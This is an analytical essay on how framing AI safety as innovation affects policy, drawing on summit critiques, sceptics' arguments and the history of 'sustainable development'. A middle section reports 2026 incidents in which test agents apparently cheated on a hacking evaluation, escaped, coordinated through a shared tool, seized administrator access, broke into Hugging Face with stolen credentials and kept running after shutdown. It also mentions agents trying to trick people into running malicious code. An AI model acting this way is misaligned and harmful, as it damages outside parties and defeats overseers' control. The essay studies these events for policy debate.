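The same survey is some evidence against the view that catastrophic risks in particular are neglected. Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched companies' technical documents from 2022 to 2025 and found growing attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Similarly, most of the developers' voluntary safety frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report* cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, several cover AI that automates AI research, and xAI's covers loss of control. The frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images.

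A strict ranking by private return would predict the opposite. The founders' beliefs, fear of regulation and governments' interest in weapons probably explain some of the difference. Still, listing a risk in a document takes little effort, and outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Companies' published research was closer to what the selection argument predicts, at least until recently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It puts 39% under better use of human feedback, which also makes products more useful, and none under controlling AI systems that might be misaligned.

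### Remedies that become hard to propose

The frame may also affect which measures officials propose. At a meeting meant to speed up innovation, a proposal for better standards fits the agenda, but a proposal to delay a model, or not to build it, seems to miss the point. Officials may therefore stop making such proposals even if they privately think them sensible. Similarly, Abiri argues that policymakers who accept that regulation must harm competitiveness "forfeit the tools needed to channel innovation toward beneficial ends".

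Critics saw the largest risks left out at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, described discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called the declaration's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Mowshowitz's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* included a reaction from Stephen Casper, who asked readers to imagine a climate summit that raised millions for fossil fuels and produced an agreement that "didn't even mention climate change".

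Peter Wildeford also warned that voluntary commitments risk "safety washing" and backtracking. Safetywashing means presenting ordinary product improvements or token measures as progress on safety. Critics consider it worse than saying nothing, because people who hear that governments and companies are working on safety may stop demanding it. They would count a fix for wrong answers as safetywashing if a company offered it as proof that it was dealing with loss of control, but not if the company described it accurately.

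The accusation fits voluntary commitments better than it fits the Paris summit, where the main complaint was that organisers had left out the largest risks. It doesn't fit every commitment, though. Mowshowitz thought Meta's safety framework showed disdain for the whole exercise, but that Microsoft's and Amazon's were genuine attempts to work out when a model would be too dangerous to release.

People could still raise severe risks. Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, partly because it didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". In the RUSI commentary *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Campos and Touzet (2025) called the summit a setback for managing AI risks. But they thought Britain might use its safety expertise "as a competitive advantage in the AI race", which is an innovation argument for work on catastrophic risk.

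### Counting adoption

A ministry that promotes AI will probably measure its success by how many firms use AI and how much money investors put into it. By those measures, any rule that reduces use is a failure, even if it was meant to reduce use. Tsoy found that minimum safety standards raise spending on safety, but that strict ones cut profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Someone who cared mainly about safety might accept those effects, but they would count heavily against a policy judged by adoption. A campaign to get people to rely less on chatbots would look bad for the same reason.

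Complaints about a faulty product show up in surveys and sales figures within months, and officials can take credit when the complaints fall. Prevented disasters don't show up in these figures, for the same reason that customers can't tell a careless examiner from a careful one until a disaster happens.

Judgments of the Paris summit depended heavily on what people counted. Campos and Touzet thought it had failed on risk but also called it a successful fundraiser. President Macron had announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The concern that officials' figures will lead them to neglect the largest risks is only a prediction, however, and a ministry could avoid the problem by also counting dangerous capabilities tested or serious incidents reported.

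### Who decides what counts as safe

Companies usually know better than officials what helps or hinders their products, so if the purpose of safety is innovation, it is natural to ask them what safety should involve. The American car industry once had that kind of influence over car safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the industry's slogan, the "three E's: Engineering, Education, and Enforcement", as a way to shift the focus of safety away from vehicles, so that manufacturers could avoid responsibility for their designs. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the campaigner Ralph Nader argued that safety had to include what a car's design did to passengers and pedestrians.

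Critics see a similar influence over AI standards. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that the tech industry dominates the European bodies that set AI standards. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, says that race dynamics increase lobbying for deregulation and help providers of general-purpose AI create de facto standards.

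The June 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) raised the same worry. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) ask, "Who defines the 'standards' in CAISI?" They note that OpenAI had proposed turning the institute into a single "front door" between companies and the federal government. They describe a focus on security as measurable "but potentially narrow", whereas they say safety implies a broader commitment to preventing long-term and catastrophic harm. Carvão (2025), writing the day after the announcement, found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because the centre was to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

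Carvão and colleagues analysed the 10,068 public comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. They classed 41% of submissions from large technology companies as supporting faster development with fewer limits, while nearly 94% of civil society respondents focused on safety, responsible AI and the public interest. People who send comments to the government are not typical of the public, so these figures reflect the views of organised groups more than those of voters.

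Not every supporter of safeguards minded the new names. When Britain renamed its institute, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on". Carson also welcomed the American centre's focus on security and evaluating models, and said in a statement from his organisation that the challenge for lawmakers was to give the centre enough money and authority.

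Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give a fuller account of how companies take over the definition of safety. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Their account starts with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk people already accept. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should calculate the risks and society should decide which to accept. Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI, so companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own.

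Khlaaf and Myers West call the result "safety revisionism" because companies use engineers' terms to mean different things. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies use the term for general-purpose models and claim, for example, that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. An official may then think that a model has met a standard nobody has applied to it.

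But Khlaaf and Myers West don't support the selection argument. They consider existential risks speculative, and think that talk of these risks and of an arms race with China helped the industry lower safety standards for military AI. In their account, fear of catastrophe helped companies take charge and weakened ordinary safety engineering. Their paper is good support for the claim that companies can gain the authority to define safety, but it suggests that presenting AI safety in terms of catastrophe or national security can give them that authority too.

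### Whether the frame causes anything

A sceptic could reply that if companies and governments want faster AI development, they will weaken safety rules whatever language they use, and will choose language that suits the decision. On this view, changing the words back would achieve nothing. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of how AI executives speak and write, attributes the shift from safety toward action and innovation to "powerful technological, commercial, and political forces". Transformer notes that a former French digital minister, Cédric O, had cofounded Mistral, the AI company that France promoted at the Paris summit. The European guidelines of 2019 also partly support the sceptic, because the experts who lost the argument blamed the removal of the red lines on industry representatives, not on a choice of words.

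If company power alone explains which safety measures governments drop, they would drop those that powerful companies oppose, such as binding rules, and keep the rest. If the innovation frame matters too, they would also drop measures that companies don't mind but that do nothing for innovation. Publicly funded research on loss of control is a good test because it costs companies nothing and might even help them. If a government adopted the innovation frame, cut this research and kept equally expensive work on chatbot accuracy, lobbying would be a poor explanation for the cut.

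Countries that have the frame but lack a large AI industry are also a useful comparison. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an essay on African AI policy, finds that governments tend to lead with opportunity and that the structural risks of advanced AI are largely absent from the discussion. It attributes this to a preoccupation with catching up, and argues that the trade-off between safety and innovation is largely artificial. African governments have few big domestic AI developers to please, so the frame is a more plausible cause of the omission there than in California. But they also need foreign investment, and their officials may have concluded that countries that don't build the most advanced models can do little about them.

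Nader's book is an example of a frame changing before policy did. American carmakers were still very powerful in 1966, when Congress passed a law on federal vehicle safety standards. However, General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and the scandal probably helped the law pass as much as the new definition of safety did.

Experiments can separate the two causes more cleanly, since a researcher can give randomly chosen people the same proposal with different justifications. But they measure how wording affects citizens, who aren't lobbied as ministers are. For governments, the closest equivalent is a change of language without a change of ministers. Britain renamed its institute under the same government that had run it for the previous seven months, whereas the American renaming followed a change of president. A shift in the British institute's work would therefore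 be better evidence that the frame matters. However, the British renaming came days after Vice President Vance had attacked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, so American pressure may have affected both the name and the work.

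## The case that catastrophic risk had too much attention already

Some people were pleased that the Paris summit dropped the largest risks. They think governments had spent more time on loss of control and human extinction since 2023 than the evidence justified, so a frame that gives these dangers lower priority corrects a mistake. Some of them find the scenarios too speculative to base policy on. Others object that talk of extinction leaves out subjects such as discrimination, working conditions and ordinary engineering. A few distrust any policy that governments present as safety. The innovation frame helps some of these people and works against others, and several of them also criticize it.

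### Too speculative to steer policy

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed the Paris summit as a chance to marginalise existential risks "once and for all". MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, blames two open letters from 2023 for the attention these risks received. One called for a pause in AI development, and the other compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In MacCarthy's account, ministers were embarrassed to endorse what looked like science fiction but afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted the term "AI safety", which could cover both the letter-writers' fears and the dangers officials believed in.

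The essay treats AI help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation as real and urgent risks, and MacCarthy would regret it if governments downgraded bias as well. So the only catastrophic risk MacCarthy would drop is loss of control. Presenting AI safety as innovation does lower the priority of that risk, but also of testing whether AI models can help people make weapons. MacCarthy's programme depends on public testing institutes, which are easier to justify on grounds of security than of innovation.

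The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more developed argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that research could show the risk was zero all along. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either 0% or 100%, and better measurements could settle which. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation probably wouldn't settle whether a war will happen.

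They had reasons to think the risk might be zero. Before an organisation trusts a system with important decisions, the system has to work reliably on less important ones. A robot that was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and tried to steal them would fail at this stage, and its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. A system that hid its aims would be harder to catch, but they saw deception as an engineering problem and expected AI to help detect it.

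They conclude that policy should favour resilience, the capacity to limit and absorb harm, over nonproliferation, which restricts who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on releasing model weights. They argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are only personal judgements, because there are no similar past events to count, and that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on such a contested basis. They also doubt that restrictions would work, since the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. If a few companies did control AI, they argue, one leak or shared flaw could affect everybody.

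They would put the main defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or phishing, but an email filter can look for suspicious patterns. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of dangerous materials. These defences would also partly protect against a misaligned system, so a government wouldn't have to decide who is right about misalignment before funding them.

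Narayanan and Kapoor agree with supporters of the innovation frame that the choice between regulation and innovation is a false one. Their example is small drones, which spread quickly in the United States after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. But the harms they rank above misalignment include mass surveillance, inequality and job losses, which come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. The frame does little to address these harms, because the organisations that buy the AI often gain from them. The frame also fits poorly with their view of research. If the risk of misalignment is uncertain in the way the asteroid's was, governments should pay to find out more, and Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. A government that cut research on loss of control because the research did nothing for growth would be acting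 against their advice.

### The agents that broke out

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. They found a previously unknown weakness in another company's software, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police about five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

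Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reconstructed the timeline from OpenAI's disclosures. On 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but didn't shut anything down. In late June, a security alert led staff to a shared software tool through which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including credentials and ways to exploit software. Staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of the tool. OpenAI partly fixed the problem and resumed the tests two days later. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. OpenAI shut the research models down on 23 July, but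 on 29 July found one version still running.

The day before OpenAI's announcement, the company had disclosed that another unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026). In August, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen OpenAI and Anthropic agents take unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. The same day, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed two more escapes.

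These incidents are strong evidence against part of the 2025 argument. MacCarthy listed cyberattacks among the real risks and loss of control among the imaginary ones, but no person ordered the cyberattack on Hugging Face. MacCarthy also cited the Bletchley declaration's warning about "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as an example of the old preoccupation, but that warning describes the July incident fairly well. The essay appeared seventeen months before the attack, so it does not address this evidence.

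The incidents also contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's robot example. OpenAI's agents broke rules to get a good result, as the robot did, but OpenAI kept running the tests for eight weeks after the first warning signs. The company may have had earlier warnings. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* cites a Financial Times report that earlier tests had shown models could escape and attempt real damage, and that OpenAI had been told its training approach could lead to a hacking incident.

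The incidents are much weaker evidence of extinction risk. The agents stole test answers, and Hugging Face survived the attack. Nobody has yet seen an AI system kill large numbers of people, and an escape from a badly guarded test doesn't show that a system could resist a determined effort to stop it. Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build AI too capable for people to control, and that making language models larger won't be enough. Even if that is right, the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to be superintelligent, and a similar group could do far more damage in a power grid or a hospital network.

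Company warnings are weaker evidence than the incidents. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities applies to this figure, since no count of past cases supports it. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suggest in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the heads of AI companies may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but they also think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. An internal OpenAI warning, like the one the Financial Times reported, is harder to explain as advertising.

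### What the sceptics now concede

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say they hadn't paid enough attention to dangers that arise before release, while companies develop and test models. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others.

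They still reject the idea that every agent that escapes is a potential catastrophe. They think governments should identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. They also argue that extra money would do more good spent on control, meaning limits on what agents can do, than on alignment. They think known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but will stop being enough unless companies and governments invest in better ones. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

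They also see some support for their original view, because people discovered the agents' misbehaviour while it was still far from causing serious harm, and the agents covered their tracks badly. That is reassuring about 2026, but it depends on people continuing to notice misbehaviour early. Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI had confirmed that its own models were involved.

The two have also said what would change their minds. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the framework as correct "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example through AI that improves itself. In late September, Narayanan wrote that people could lose control of AI if its development became a closed loop without them, and that this loop would be a better target for regulation than the computing power used in training. He quoted a new OpenAI post, which warned that such a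 process could leave humans "losing practical control over AI development". By late 2026, two of the best-known sceptics wanted more money for controlling AI agents and were open to regulating self-improving AI. Neither measure has much to do with adoption or growth, and rules on self-improvement could slow innovation.

### Extinction talk and neglected harms

Other critics think extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports on a review of 383 AI safety papers published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that public debate equates safety with the extreme scenarios anyway, which sidelines engineers who are fixing today's systems and makes practical lawmakers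 wary of a subject that sounds like science fiction.

The review supports the claim that safety is a broad field. It gives less support to the claim that a focus on extinction crowds out other work, because hardly any of the papers it covered were about extinction, so the complaint has to be about politics and the press. A count of papers can't show whether reading about extinction makes people care less about other harms, though experiments can test this. Kasirzadeh still considers existential risk a legitimate subject, and thinks that visible progress on present dangers could help sustain long-term work on it.

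Kasirzadeh proposes mandatory tests of whether systems withstand attack, a confidential register of near misses like the one in aviation, and expert bodies that check companies' claims. Presenting safety as innovation suits some of these proposals, because reliable systems and clear standards appeal to customers and investors. That framing does much less for the victims of biased lending or workplace surveillance, who don't buy the software.

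The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, is more hostile to presenting AI safety as innovation. It calls tests of what a model can do, and attempts to make it misbehave, a "weak substitute" for the established methods of checking whether a military system is fit for its purpose. It wants to return to those methods, which would slow the military's adoption of AI, so a ministry that measured its progress by adoption would dislike them. But AI Now also makes a security argument, warning that weak standards could put American forces at a disadvantage against China, even though its researchers blame talk of an arms race for lowering those standards.

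Several people read the attack on Hugging Face as support for ordinary safety rules. Klonick accepts that the safety community "can plausibly claim vindication", because enthusiasts had often dismissed this scenario as speculative. But OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards for the test. Klonick thinks a story about an overly powerful machine leads politicians to the wrong remedy, such as a law requiring kill switches. Klonick would instead require companies to report incidents and let independent auditors examine their tests, and would make them liable for harm to outsiders. Nguyen and colleagues see "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled", and fear that words like "rogue" help the company defend itself.

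Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column by Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that OpenAI can be responsible for its models and still not fully control them. That seems right. Carelessness explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them worked together to break into another company. Nor does it reduce the risk of losing control, since a company's carelessness is one of the likelier causes. Much of what Klonick and Kasirzadeh recommend would help against both carelessness and loss of control. For example, a duty to report near misses might have brought in outsiders in May.

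Klonick also describes how the incident became a sales opportunity when OpenAI offered Hugging Face access to the defensive abilities of the models that had attacked it. The offer applied the innovation frame to a loss of control by presenting another product as the remedy.

### Distrust of safety in any frame

Some critics think that replacing "safety" with "innovation" misses the problem. Chen (2023), policy director of the research group Data & Society, wrote *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* just after the Bletchley summit, when the US government was using "safe AI" to cover both extinction and harms to workers, tenants and minorities. Chen thought this was clever politics but feared its effect on people who wanted larger changes. Chen drew a comparison from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of President Truman's administration, which promoted racial equality through a "right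 to safety" from lawless violence. According to Murakawa, this made police violence seem legitimate as long as officers followed procedure, and reformers ended up modernising police bureaucracy. Chen expected AI policy to produce audits and reports in the same way, while companies kept collecting people's data and weakening workers' power.

Chen would gain nothing from the innovation frame, because it favours audits and treats data collection as a resource for growth. But Chen criticised the broad safety label, including its use for extinction risk, so returning to the language of the Bletchley summit wouldn't answer that criticism.

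The essay is from 2023 and doesn't deal with agents. The closest to an update is a later article by Ranjit Singh, co-author of a Data & Society report on oversight. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) examines how METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and whether its planned remedies would work. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that worry about whether companies would invite it back had influenced decisions during drafting. Chen feared roughly this kind of audit, one that leaves the company's own decisions alone. Singh proposes giving more power to those who check, including a safety team that can refuse to let a test restart.

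Libertarians make the opposite objection, that safety politics gives the authorities too much power. In Reason magazine in September 2026, Matthew Petti argued that fear of superintelligence leads would-be regulators, including the heads of AI companies, to try to keep the technology in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". He argued that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public knowing less about AI and without the tools to defend itself. The innovation frame mostly supports this position, because it favours open access and treats restrictions as a drawback. It no longer does so when innovation policy helps established companies, as OpenAI's proposal for a single "front door" to the federal government might have done.

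The July attack gives Petti some support. According to Platformer, Hugging Face couldn't use the best American models to defend itself because the Trump administration had made companies limit the models' hacking abilities, so it turned to Chinese models that anyone can download. But Platformer notes that developers can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights, whereas a company that runs its own model can close an attacker's account. An open model as capable as the best closed ones might help attackers more than defenders.

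## How "sustainable development" changed environmental policy

Governments have linked AI safety to innovation for less than a decade, too short a time to see the results. They have linked environmental protection to economic growth for about forty years, under the name "sustainable development", and in that time they have dealt with some environmental harms very well and others badly. This history can show which harms get addressed when protection is tied to growth, though it is harder to tell how much of the outcome the link caused.

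### From limits to growth

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, a private international group of scientists, business leaders and officials. The team had built a computer model in which population, industry, food production, pollution and the use of non-renewable resources all affect one another. They concluded that if existing trends continued, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, and that the most likely result would be a sudden, uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity.

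*The Limits to Growth* used a riddle to explain how suddenly growth could reach its limits. A lily that doubles in size every day will cover a pond in 30 days, and the pond's owner decides to cut it back once it covers half the water. That happens on day 29, which leaves one day to act. The report proposed moving from growth to a stable "global equilibrium" that could meet everyone's basic needs. In Entman's terms, growth was the problem and ending it was the remedy.

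In June of the same year, governments met in Stockholm for the first major UN conference on the environment. Many poorer countries feared that rich ones would use environmental concerns to hold back their industry. The declaration that the conference adopted (United Nations, 1972) addressed this fear by attributing most environmental problems in developing countries to under-development and by stating, in its eleventh principle, that environmental policies should not harm those countries' chances of developing. Its sixth principle requires states to halt discharges of poisons that exceed nature's capacity to make them harmless, with no exception for cost.

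The phrase "sustainable development" is often traced to the *World conservation strategy*, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) published in 1980 with the UN's environment programme and the conservation charity WWF. The STEPS Centre, a British research group, lists its aims as maintaining essential ecological processes, preserving genetic diversity and using species and ecosystems sustainably. IUCN also wanted freer trade, more aid and faster growth in the poorest countries, and argued that conservation needed these as much as development did. It asked rich people to restrain, and preferably reduce, their demands on resources. Talbot, then IUCN's director-general, argued cautiously in *The World's Conservation Strategy* that industrial development was "not necessarily incompatible" with protecting the environment. His argument parallels the claim that AI safety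 does not hinder innovation.

The UN then asked Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former environment minister and prime minister of Norway, to chair the World Commission on Environment and Development. Some people had wanted it to study only the environment. In the foreword to its report, *Our Common Future* (1987), Brundtland said this would have been a grave mistake, because defending nature separately from human needs had given the word "environment" a "connotation of naivety in some political circles". Amodei makes a similar complaint about the people who warned loudest about AI in 2023. Khan (1998) recounts that the commission's secretary-general, Jim MacNeill, called the report "a political document". MacNeill thought sustainable development was the idea in it that had caught governments' attention.

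The commission defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The definition implied limits, but "not absolute limits", because they depended partly on technology and social organisation, which people could improve. The commission thought the world economy, then worth $13 trillion, could grow five- to tenfold in the next half century. Fifteen years after *The Limits to Growth*, it called for a new era of growth as part of the solution to environmental problems.

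The commission made harder demands in the rest of the report. It asked the rich to live within the planet's ecological means, warned of painful choices, and wanted economic ministries to take responsibility for the damage their policies did. It also explained why people borrow from the future: future generations "do not vote", have no financial power and can't challenge today's decisions. The selection argument about AI starts from a similar fact, that many possible victims aren't customers. But nothing in the report could stop a government from welcoming the commission's call for growth and ignoring everything else.

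### What each side gave up at Rio

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, 178 states adopted a declaration of 27 principles, according to a later United Nations review. The *1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* includes a right to development and makes environmental protection an integral part of development. Under Principle 12, states should promote an open economic system that leads to growth, so that they can deal better with environmental damage. Under Principle 15, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action, but this applies only to "cost-effective" measures.

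Bernstein (2012), in *Grand Compromises in Global Governance*, describes Rio as a bargain between the rich North and the poorer South. Rich countries accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that every country should protect the environment but those with more money and more of the blame should do more. They did not press for the environment to override other aims. Poorer countries accepted environmental obligations and a market-based world economy, and mostly stopped trying to rewrite its rules as they had in earlier negotiations. In return they hoped for substantial new money, which never came. The United States never fully accepted the differentiated responsibilities either.

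Environmentalists who had wanted limits on growth lost the most. In 1980 IUCN presented growth and trade partly as means to conservation. By 1992, in Bernstein's account, negotiators broadly agreed that environmental protection should serve economic development. Each step toward this reversal looked like a reasonable way to win over people who would otherwise have refused. The same reversal could happen with AI if ministers go from saying that safety helps innovation to saying that safety is worth doing because it helps innovation.

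### What critics made of the term

Critics soon complained that the term could mean almost anything. In a 1991 literature review, the Indian researcher Sharachchandra Lélé distinguished three senses of sustainability, according to a Washington State University summary. It can mean sustaining anything at all, sustaining the ecological basis of human life, or sustaining its social basis. A minister who promises "sustainable growth" may only be promising growth that lasts. Lélé thought this breadth made the idea politically strong but left its supporters confused about how growth affects poverty and nature, which led to contradictory policies on trade, farming and forests. "Safe and trustworthy AI" is a similarly broad phrase.

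Ecological modernisation, the more precise idea that cutting pollution can be profitable, soon became "the dominant interpretation" of sustainable development, in a phrase Berger quotes. Hajer, in *The Politics of Environmental Discourse*, treats ecological modernisation as a new political language in which managing the environment is a "positive sum game", and shows how it developed through the disputes over acid rain in Britain and the Netherlands.

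The German political scientist Martin Jänicke, who helped to develop the idea of ecological modernisation in Berlin in the early 1980s, uses traffic noise to explain the idea and its limits in *Ecological Modernization* (2000). A government can compensate people for the noise, insulate their homes, get manufacturers to build quieter engines, or reduce traffic. Ecological modernisation means building quieter engines. Companies can sell those, so competition helps to spread them. Nobody makes money by reducing traffic, so that remedy depends entirely on politics.

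Jänicke supports ecological modernisation and thinks governments should use it first, to gain speed and public acceptance before they attempt harder changes. But it doesn't work where no marketable technology exists. In 2000 such problems included species loss, soil erosion, nuclear waste storage and climate change. Jänicke also thought it unsuitable for acute risks that need immediate defence.

Even when cleaner technology exists, growth can cancel its benefits. Japanese industry saved large amounts of energy and raw materials between 1973 and 1985, but it grew so fast that the savings disappeared. Companies that lose sales to cleaner technology also look for new business. Power companies found new uses for electricity when efficient appliances reduced their sales, and chlorine producers found new markets when pressure from environmental campaigns shrank their old ones.

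Jänicke also found that clean technologies rarely spread without political help, and that voluntary measures work better when the state credibly threatens regulation. The Porter hypothesis, too, is about well-designed rules, not about leaving companies alone. A government that described AI safety as profitable but ruled out regulation would lack much of what made the environmental version work.

In *Liberal Environmentalism and Global Environmental Governance*, Steven Bernstein (2002) criticizes international norms that make environmental protection depend on maintaining a liberal economic order, which he calls "liberal environmentalism". After the Second World War, Western governments opened their markets but kept the power to protect employment and welfare at home. Many supporters of sustainable development hoped to fit the world economy around environmental aims in a similar way. Bernstein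 argues that the Rio agreements instead fitted environmental aims around the market. Trade ministers negotiating the World Trade Organization cited Principle 12 of the Rio Declaration as proof that open trade and environmental protection need not conflict. At the 2002 summit in Johannesburg, several Northern delegations worked hard to ensure that the new texts didn't undermine trade agreements.

### Whether anything can replace lost nature

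Economists turned the old debate about limits to growth into a question of whether other kinds of wealth can substitute for nature. Suppose a country's wealth consists of produced capital such as machines, human capital such as skills, and natural capital such as forests. Under weak sustainability, the total must not fall, so a country may lose nature if it gains enough other wealth. Under strong sustainability, natural capital must not fall either, or at least the parts with no substitute must survive. A country that fells a forest worth 10 and builds schools worth 12 passes the weak test but fails the strong one.

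Herman Daly, an American ecological economist, defended the strong view with the example of fishing. The number of boats limits the catch while the sea is full of fish, but extra boats add nothing once the fish are nearly gone. Daly concluded that produced and natural capital usually work together and that one can't simply replace the other.

The economist Eric Neumayer, in *Weak versus Strong Sustainability*, argued that science can't settle the general dispute, because the answer depends on what people will be able to substitute for nature in future. But Neumayer thought there was a good case for preserving some parts of nature, such as the climate and the ozone layer, because they support life and their loss could be irreversible.

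The innovation frame usually assumes something like the weak view. On that view, medical breakthroughs count as gains, biased loans count as losses, and policy should maximise the difference. Someone who thinks no amount of economic growth could make up for losing control of AI takes the strong view of that harm, but might still take the weak view of many product failures, such as giving customers the wrong refund rules.

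### Which harms governments dealt with

City air is the clearest success in rich countries. Between 1970 and 2020, American emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78%, while the economy more than tripled. This supports the claim that environmental protection need not hinder growth, but gives less support to the idea that governments need an argument about growth before they act. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 seventeen years before the Brundtland report, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the law bars the regulator from considering cost when it sets national air quality standards. People could see and smell the pollution, the victims voted, and companies could sell filters, catalytic converters and cleaner fuel.

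The ozone layer is a harder case for the selection argument. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The harm was invisible, global and delayed, and nobody could trace a particular skin cancer to a particular spray can. Producers disputed the science for years. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back this research around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

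British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont supported international limits and stepped up its work on substitutes. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFCs and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. They later tightened it into a full phase-out. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the planet to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040.

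The Montreal Protocol, one of the most successful treaties in history, addressed ozone depletion, a potentially catastrophic harm that the profit motive had done little to prevent. Governments justified the treaty mainly as a way to protect health and the environment. DuPont's interests mattered too, but they changed after regulation became likely, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. This sequence suggests that the threat of binding rules can create a commercial interest in safety. However, some of the replacement gases that companies sold turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to cut those too.

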